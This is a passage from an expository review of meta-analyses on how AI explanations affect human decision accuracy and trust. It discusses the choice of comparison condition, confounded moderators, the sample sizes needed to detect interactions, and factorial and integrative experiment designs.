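A *fixed-effect* model assumes one true effect and gives a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.43. A *random-effects* model assumes the true effect varies between studies and estimates the average. It adds the extra 0.12 to each study's variance, which widens the interval to −0.25 to 0.65. It also makes the studies' weights more equal. A study with 200 people per group would get four times the weight of one with 50 under the fixed-effect model, but only about 1.2 times under the random-effects model.

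To look for moderators, the analyst can compare the averages of two groups of studies (a subgroup comparison) or fit a line through the results (a meta-regression). If experts made up none of the participants in study A, half in B and all in C, this line would fit perfectly:

effect = 0.6 − 0.8 × share of experts

The fit would be just as good for any other factor that happened to rise in equal steps from A to C.

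### Explanations compared with what?

The largest meta-analysis of how explanations affect decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on decisions that are either right or wrong. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 articles, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine. All three compared explained AI advice with two alternatives.

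| Meta-analysis | Articles | Effect compared with no help (95% interval) | Effect compared with AI advice alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag (2024) | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag (2026) | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, as in many of these experiments, the latest figures correspond to gains of about 5 points over no help and 1 point over AI advice alone. The three analyses share many articles, so they aren't independent evidence, but adding new studies barely changed the averages.

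The apparent effect of explanations therefore depends heavily on the comparison condition. Suppose two research teams ran otherwise identical experiments, one with an unaided control group and the other with a control group that saw only the AI's advice. The first team would probably report that explainable AI improves decisions, and the second that explanations make little difference.

This contrast also appears within single experiments, where the tasks and participants are the same. The table shows four tasks from the data Schemmer and colleagues collected. The first two come from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), the third from the experiment on meals by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, and the fourth from a study by Carton and colleagues.

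| Task | No help | AI advice | AI advice with explanation | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Predicting reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Judging the fat in meals | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| Spotting toxic comments | 54.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% | −0.31 | −0.02 |

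Advice with explanations raised accuracy for meals by 27.5 points over no help, but advice alone raised it by 21.5. An abstract could truthfully report either the 27.5-point gain or the 6 points that explanations added.

Reviews that count positive results can mix the two comparisons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies (68%) reported better diagnoses. In one example, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included explanations. Much of that gain may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

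Chance can explain many of the remaining conflicts. If explanations add 0.09 to the effect of AI advice, an experiment with 100 people per group has about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result. Most such experiments would report no effect, and a few would report a benefit several times its true size.

The comparison conditions also differ. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the AI's advice. Haag's average therefore includes some studies that measured what explanations added to an answer with a confidence score and others that measured what they added to an answer alone.

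### Risk of bias and the type of explanation

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Studies were marked down if, for example, they didn't describe how they assigned people to groups or removed participants after assigning them. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The table shows the effect of adding explanations to AI advice, by risk of bias and by type of explanation, in both versions of the analysis.

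| Subgroup | Haag (2024) | Haag (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Feature attributions | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In the 2026 version, the effect rises steadily with the risk of bias, and the three levels differ significantly (p = 0.02). The steady rise is less convincing than the high figure for the riskiest studies, because the middle group had the smallest effect in 2024 and its latest interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls from 0.09 to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The evidence that explanations help beyond AI advice therefore depends partly on the four high-risk studies. The larger effects in those four could also come from easier tasks or better explanations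 rather than bias.

The types of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and their ranking by effect size changed completely as studies were added. Feature attributions had the smallest effect in 2024 and the largest in 2026. This instability is a good reason not to choose an explanation from either ranking, but it doesn't show that the types are equally useful. The latest interval for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) includes both harms and benefits more than twice the size of the overall average.

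Eight of the 27 articles tested more than one type of explanation, which allows a more precise comparison. Comparing types within an experiment holds the task, the AI and the pool of participants constant, whereas the subgroup comparison mixes these experiments with others that tested only one type.

### How much variation is left to explain

The comparison with AI advice alone includes 68 estimates and has a *Q* of 133, whereas chance would produce about 67. When Haag removed the five estimates furthest from what the model predicted, *Q* fell to 73, compared with an expected 62, and *I²* fell from 50% to 15%. Those five estimates therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the variation beyond chance. The average effect hardly changed, at 0.10.

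The widths of the published intervals imply, very roughly, that leaving out the five reduced the standard deviation of the true effects from about 0.2 to just under 0.1. With all 68 estimates, most true effects would lie between about −0.3 and 0.5, so explanations would do harm in a substantial minority of settings. Without the five, most would lie between about −0.1 and 0.3, which would leave fairly little variation for moderators to explain.

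Removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike. About three of 68 estimates should pass the cut-off by chance even if the model is correct, so passing it doesn't mean that a result is wrong. The five removed results could be flukes, or they could come from flawed studies or from settings where some moderator had its strongest effect.

Haag also removed some moderators before the analysis to make the studies more comparable. Where an article tested both real and random explanations, he kept only the real ones. He left out the least accurate AI in one experiment and cases unlike the AI's training data in another. For a study that used simple and complex visual tasks, he averaged accuracy over both, although different displays had helped with each in the original study. He also excluded experiments in which people predicted the AI's output. These choices make the average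 easier to interpret, but they also mean that a low *I²* is little evidence of whether faithfulness, AI accuracy or task difficulty matters.

Results vary much more when the comparison is with people who had no help. Removing three outlying estimates from this comparison lowered the average from 0.52 to 0.40, but *I²* only fell from 86% to 84%. This variation is unsurprising because the result depends on how much the AI's advice improves on what people can do alone, which differs greatly between tasks.

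Some variation between studies may come from the standardised scale used to pool them. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 75%, and people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person judges 10 cases, the standardised mean difference is about 0.33. With 40 cases each, the same 5-point gain becomes about 0.57, because chance adds less to the spread of scores. In a meta-analysis, this difference in test length could look like a difference in how well explanations work.

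The 68 estimates are also not fully independent, because many experiments tested several explanations with the same task and AI. Haag divided each control group among its comparisons, which avoids counting people twice but does not account for what else those comparisons share. His interval of 0.01 to 0.16 is therefore probably somewhat too narrow. *AutoAnalysis* addresses this by estimating the variation within experiments separately from the variation between them.

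### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it (*I²* = 78%). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

In an experiment with two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.4, more than four times the effect of explanations on decision accuracy. This would fit the experiments in which explanations raised people's confidence much more than their performance. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, and a correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it understandable.

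Other reviews have counted results instead of pooling them. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, five of ten studies found that explanations increased trust, two found both increases and decreases, two found no effect and one reached no conclusion. The medical imaging review found increases in 24 of 33 assessments (73%). *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes mixed results across 20 papers, including some in which explanations slowed people down or increased their mental workload. These counts show that explanations don't always increase trust, but they weight small and large studies equally and don't measure the size of the changes.

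### Factors that occur together

Each experiment in a meta-analysis may have randomly assigned people to explanations, but participants' expertise and task difficulty were not randomized across experiments. Researchers who recruit professionals also tend to choose professional tasks, so the two factors often occur together.

Suppose five studies give novices hard cases and find an average effect of 0.5, while five others give experts easy cases and find −0.1. An analyst fits this equation, in which *expert* and *easy* are each either 0 or 1:

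effect = *a* + *b*·expert + *c*·easy

The novice studies show that *a* is 0.5. The expert studies show that *a* + *b* + *c* is −0.1, so *b* + *c* must be −0.6. But *expert* and *easy* have the same value in every study, so the data contain nothing that would divide the −0.6 between them. All the following answers fit perfectly:

| Account | *b* (expertise) | *c* (easy cases) | Predicted effect for experts on hard cases |
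|---|---|---|---|
| Only expertise matters | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only difficulty matters | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both matter equally | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| The two work in opposite directions | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

A bank whose experienced officers handle its hardest applications needs the figure in the last column, which could be anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. More studies of the same two kinds would not narrow that range.

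Partial overlap between two factors makes the estimate of each one's effect less precise. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9 across studies, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what it would be if the factors were unrelated. The analyst would need roughly five times as many studies for the same precision, and the field has only a few dozen.

Schemmer and colleagues compared AI advice with explanations to no help, and found an average effect of 0.72 on tasks with text but only 0.01 on tasks with tables of data (p < 0.0001). However, the eight estimates for tables came from two articles, and seven of them concerned predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth, for predicting income, was 0.78, higher than the average for text. The apparent effect of tables could therefore be due to the difficulty of predicting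 what defendants will do, which is hard for both people and AI. Because the comparison was with no help, the results may also reflect the AI's advice more than the explanations.

One of the two articles, by Liu and colleagues, tested both kinds of data. The effects were 0.62 to 0.69 for guessing people's professions from short biographies and −0.22 to 0.08 for the two tasks about defendants. Differences between research teams therefore can't be the whole cause, but the tasks still differed in both data type and subject.

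The same difficulty affects the much larger set of experiments in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI. Across its 1,955 estimates from 420 papers, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They also gained more when the AI was better than they were at the task, and this was more common in decision tasks. If experiments with explanations more often involved decision tasks, explanations would look helpful even if they did nothing. The researchers tested each factor separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. The link that Berger and colleagues found between feedback and the benefit of explanations is open to the same doubt.

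A meta-analysis also can't test a factor that the original papers didn't report. Haag wanted to examine the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanations, and users' trust and knowledge of AI, but most studies either didn't report these factors or differed too little on them. He also excluded 82 articles that lacked a suitable control group and eight whose researchers didn't supply the standard deviations he needed.

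### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing or that they help some people and harm others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it slightly further, but not significantly. With explanations, some clinicians improved and others got worse.

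Some of that variation must be luck, because each person would score differently on two sets of images even if the display stayed the same. But clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to benefit more from them, which suggests that at least part of the variation was real.

*I²* may not reveal that explanations help some people and harm others, because it reflects only differences between the studies' averages. Suppose explanations have an effect of 0.4 on novices and −0.4 on experts, and every study recruits equal numbers of both. Apart from chance, every study would find an average effect of zero, and *I²* would be close to zero too. The results would look like strong evidence that explanations make no difference to anyone. If the studies had recruited different proportions of experts, their averages would have differed and *I²* would have been higher.

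Opposite effects in different studies can also cancel out. Haag's analysis includes the two experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which similar images helped people with everyday photographs but made them less accurate on dog breeds. Both results are included in the average of 0.07 for example-based explanations, which doesn't describe either of them.

### Does the fit between task and explanation matter?

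Haag suggests that the type of explanation made no consistent difference because different tasks call for different types. He bases this on *cognitive fit theory*, which Iris Vessey developed in 1991 to explain conflicting results from studies of graphs and tables. According to the theory, people do better when information comes in a form that suits the task, because they don't have to convert it in their heads. For example, a graph of a borrower's repayments makes a trend easy to see, while a table is better for finding the amount paid in March.

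Haag cites one study in which people classified medical images better, and with less effort, when they saw why the AI had reached its answer than when they saw more elaborate explanations. He also suggests that counterfactual explanations may suit tasks in which people explore and learn, whereas highlighted words did little for people who had to classify comments quickly.

The account is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it. Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so he could not check whether better fit went with larger effects. The lack of a significant difference between types fits the theory if each type suits some tasks and not others, but it would also occur if type made no difference or if there were too few studies to detect one. The low *I²* after the outliers were removed counts slightly against the theory, since large differences in fit should have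 produced large differences between results. Those larger differences could still be among the five discarded estimates or the conditions that Haag left out.

His examples come mostly from separate studies with different users, tasks and outcomes, so the fit between explanation and task is only one possible reason for their results. The medical image study compared explanation types directly, but on only one task, so it cannot show that another task would favour a different type. Someone who already knows the results can also easily conclude that a successful explanation must have suited its task. The dog breed result, for instance, could come from a poor fit between examples and a difficult visual comparison, or from most people knowing little about dogs.

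The theory predicts that changing the task can reverse which of two explanations works better. Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that people did better with LIME when judging a feature's effect, but with SHAP when detecting faulty training data. The study had few people per explanation, so this reversal needs to be replicated. Haag's meta-analysis could not have detected it because it includes only the first of these tasks, and only the comparison with no help.

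## Designing studies that test moderators directly

If experts usually get the hardest cases, comparing existing studies cannot separate expertise from difficulty. A *factorial design* avoids this problem because researchers set each factor independently of the others. For example, a bank could randomly assign loan officers to four groups, with these invented results:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Effect |
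|---|---|---|---|
| Easy applications | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Hard applications | 60% | 66% | +6 points |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects, here 6 points. The hard applications were assigned to officers at random, so differences between officers are unlikely to explain the interaction. The applications must also differ only in difficulty, unlike the questions in Jia and Mu's first experiments on planted errors.

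A study could include a placebo condition, such as randomly highlighted words, to separate the effect of the information in an explanation from the effect of having something extra to read. The position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* examined 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked placebo explanations or a comparison with a baseline.

### Moderators that researchers can only sample

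Researchers can't randomly assign experience, but they can recruit experts and novices, give them the same cases, and randomly assign explanations within each group. This design measures how much the effect of explanations differs between the groups, but not why it differs. In the tutoring experiment, for instance, the tutors were also much younger than the crowd workers, so age could have contributed to any difference between them.

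A bank that only wants to know which officers should see explanations may not need to know why the effect of explanations differs between officers. If it wants to know whether training would change that effect, it could randomly assign some novices to a course.

The groups should also be about equal in size. If experts make up 10% of the sample, the study needs about 2.8 times as many participants as one with equal groups to estimate the interaction with the same precision.

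### How many participants an interaction needs

Suppose *N* people take part, half of them with explanations, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* scores has a variance of σ²/*n*, and variances add when one average is subtracted from another. The overall effect compares two groups of *N*/2, while the interaction combines four groups of *N*/4:

variance of overall effect = 2 × σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*, so standard error = 2σ/√*N*

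variance of interaction = 4 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*, so standard error = 4σ/√*N*

The estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of the overall effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the overall effect therefore needs four times the sample, and an interaction half as large needs 16 times. Andrew Gelman explains this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

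A study has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. In Haag, adding explanations to AI advice had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that benefit requires about 3,900 people, or (2.8 × 2 / 0.09)². Detecting a moderator that changes the benefit by 0.09 standard deviations requires about 15,500, or (2.8 × 4 / 0.09)².

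The table shows four ways in which an average effect of 0.09 could arise from equal numbers of novices and experts.

| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 62,000 |
| 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 15,500 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 3,900 |
| 0.29 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 800 |

The last row is the most encouraging because it shows that a change in an effect's direction can be easier to detect than the average effect. But showing that experts are harmed takes more participants than detecting the interaction, because the effect on experts (−0.11) is small.

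### Typical samples

Few studies come close to these numbers. Haag's meta-analysis had 4,589 participants across 33 studies, an average of about 140 each. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that samples usually start at around 30 people when each person sees only one condition. The largest sample it mentions had 1,250 people in five conditions.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 53 people in each of six conditions. With groups of that size, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.54 standard deviations. An interaction between two pairs of conditions would have to be about 0.77 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The sample may be large enough for the experiment's own topic, how people misinterpret explanations, but not for typical effects on decisions.

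Many researchers don't say how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs.

A power analysis based on a small earlier study can also mislead. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) used its own results to calculate that comparing six conditions would take 154 people on a credit dataset and 22,395 on the RCDV dataset. The paper attributes the gap to noisier results on RCDV. But the calculation treats the observed differences between conditions as the true ones, so chance variation in a few results could greatly change the estimated sample size.

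Small studies can also produce false moderators. Suppose explanations raise novices' accuracy by 6 points and experts' by 4, each with a standard error of 2.75. The first effect is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.15), so a researcher might conclude that explanations help only novices. But the two effects differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.9 (p = 0.61). The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many small studies report interactions.

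Even a correct test can overestimate the size of an interaction. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Gelman calculates that the estimates of such an interaction that reach significance would be, on average, more than three times its true size. Researchers with small samples should therefore report the interaction with its confidence interval and not use significance to decide whether a moderator exists.

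### Getting more from each participant

Researchers can use fewer participants by testing each person under both levels of one factor. For example, each loan officer could judge both easy and hard applications, and be randomly assigned to see explanations or not. Comparing each officer's two scores removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill.

This *mixed design* needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a design with four separate groups, where *r* is the correlation between people's scores on easy and hard applications. With a correlation of 0.5, the required sample falls from 15,500 people to about 3,900, although each person judges twice as many applications. In simulations, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that mixed designs increased statistical power by 75%. The same paper estimated that 159 recent psychology studies had a median power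 of 18% for interactions of typical size.

It is usually safer to vary the difficulty of the cases each person sees than to vary the explanations they get, because someone who has learned from an explanation can't unlearn it for the next case.

### Mapping the possible experiments

Factorial designs become unwieldy when there are many possible moderators. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose *integrative experiment design*, which has three steps:

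1. List the ways in which experiments on a topic could differ, such as the task, the participants and the pay. Each becomes a dimension of a "design space", in which every possible experiment has a position.
2. Run experiments from many parts of that space.
3. Build a theory that predicts the results, and test it on experiments that nobody has run yet.

Eight yes-or-no dimensions give 2⁸ = 256 possible experiments. Twenty give more than a million, so researchers have to choose a sample. They can choose at random or use *active learning*, in which they fit a statistical model to the first results and use it to help select the most informative experiments to run next.

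Testing more factors doesn't necessarily require more people. The same 15,500 people could test seven possible moderators of an explanation's effect, provided that half of them are at each level of each of the eight factors (the explanation and the seven moderators) and the extra variety doesn't make scores noisier. But testing whether one moderator's effect depends on another doubles the standard error again, so detecting a three-way interaction of 0.09 would take about 62,000 people.

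Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) carried out such a project in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*. In these games, players contribute money to a shared pot that benefits everyone, and some versions let them punish one another. The researchers varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Depending on the game, punishment raised players' welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%, though chance may have exaggerated these extremes because each condition had only about 20 people. A project of this size is clearly feasible with online volunteers, but recruiting 7,100 radiologists would be much harder.

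Other researchers published objections to the proposal, which Almaatouq and colleagues answer in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024):

- **The usual approach already works.** Kellen and colleagues point to research on memory, where separate experiments have built up a consistent body of knowledge, and say that conflicting results may come from hidden moderators. The reply is that experiments designed in isolation are bad at finding those moderators.
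- **Nobody knows the right dimensions.** Olsson and Galesic worry that dimensions taken from past studies will inherit their biases, and Primbs and colleagues that critics could dismiss any result by naming a missing moderator. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that researchers can add a dimension when apparently identical experiments give different results, and drop one that makes no difference. They also welcome the idea of agreeing on the dimensions in advance with researchers who hold rival theories.
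- **Results may not generalise at all.** Mandel suggests that behaviour may depend on so many factors that one experiment says little about the next. The reply is that this would be worth knowing.
- **Large laboratories would gain power.** Shea and Woolley, among others, fear that expensive projects would favour elite institutions. The reply treats this as separate from the scientific merits and says that shared projects could also let more people contribute.

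The second objection is the most serious for research on explanations. If two identical experiments each have 100 people per group, the difference between their results has a standard error of 0.2, so a missing moderator that changes the effect by 0.09 would be almost impossible to detect. But the problem is no worse than in ordinary experiments, and critics can at least see what is missing from an explicit list of dimensions.

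In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar exploration of experiments on people working with AI. As a modest first step, several teams could use the same task and AI, each varying a different pair of factors.

### Giving participants a problem they can solve

Participants may also be solving different problems from the one the researchers have in mind. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best response. The participants need to know:

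- the possible outcomes and the options open to them
- how each combination of option and outcome affects their score
- enough about how the AI's advice relates to the outcomes to work out how likely each outcome is

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with people who decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. One version of the scoring is:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
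| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is therefore better when *q* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

Suppose the researchers also tell participants that 30% of flights are delayed and that the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of on-time flights. Out of 100 flights, the AI gives 38 warnings, 24 of them correct, and misses six delays. The chance of a delay is 24/38 = 63% after a warning and 6/62 = 10% without one, so participants do best by booking unless the AI warns of a delay.

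| Strategy | Earnings per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and book every flight | $5.00 |
| Best response to the AI's advice | $34.20 |
| Know every outcome in advance | $59.00 |

Someone who earns $25 has gained $20 of the $29.20 that the advice can add, or 68%. Measured against the $59 she could earn with perfect knowledge, her gain would seem to be only 37% of what was possible, although nobody could have earned that much with the information provided.

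If the researchers don't say how common delays are, a participant might guess 10%. The chance of a delay after a warning would then be 8/26 = 31%, so booking the flight anyway is the right decision given her guess, but the researchers would count it as ignoring good advice. Frequent travellers might guess better because they know how often flights are late, and the study would then seem to show that expertise improves the use of AI advice.

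Hullman and colleagues also ask researchers to evaluate decisions with the scoring rule that determines participants' rewards, and to compare performance with the best attainable score. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that these criteria applied to the tasks in 39. All 39 studies drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven used the same scoring rule throughout.

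The requirement has limits. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment without this information can still show that explanations raised accuracy, though it can't show that people decided badly without explanations. Professionals also bring knowledge that researchers can't fully describe, so Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's prediction before that person sees the advice and treating it as part of the information available for the decision.

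### Describing the users and the task

Better reporting would make even small studies easier to compare. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis, using objective indicators such as education, years of experience, role and certificates. Only 12 of the 41 papers in their table tested a system with the subject experts it was meant for. They also recommend repeating earlier studies with different groups of users.

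Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies rarely reported how complex the task was or how clear-cut the cases were. A loan officer may not need an explanation to reject a hopeless application, so a study with many such cases could find no benefit even if explanations help with borderline ones.

Certificates and years of experience are easy to report but don't guarantee skill, as the tutoring experiment showed. Testing participants on a few cases without AI help would measure skill more directly and also show whether they or the AI were better at the task.

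### The same approach for faithfulness tests

Factorial designs are much cheaper for faithfulness tests because these tests need no participants. Three criteria, four replacement values, five explanation sizes and three models make 180 combinations, and a computer can often run them all on the same inputs. Researchers should publish the ranking of explanation methods for each combination, or at least say which choices reverse it, because an average over the 180 could hide the reversals.

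Some combinations deserve more weight than others. Shanklin and colleagues ask researchers to state the choices behind a faithfulness score and justify them by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose. For a credit-denial notice, the results that matter most use an applicant who only just qualified as the reference, but a bank should still report whether its ranking of reasons changes with how it treats factors that act together.

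### What to vary, fix and report

| | Studies with people | Faithfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vary | The explanation, including advice alone and a placebo, and one or two suspected moderators | The criterion, replacement value, explanation size and model |
| Fix | The AI's advice, pay, training and all other conditions across groups | The inputs, and any choice that the explanation's use justifies |
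| Report | Users' knowledge, case difficulty, the accuracy of people and AI alone, what participants were told, the best attainable score, and each interaction with its confidence interval | The ranking for each combination, the reason for each fixed choice, and the choices that remain open |
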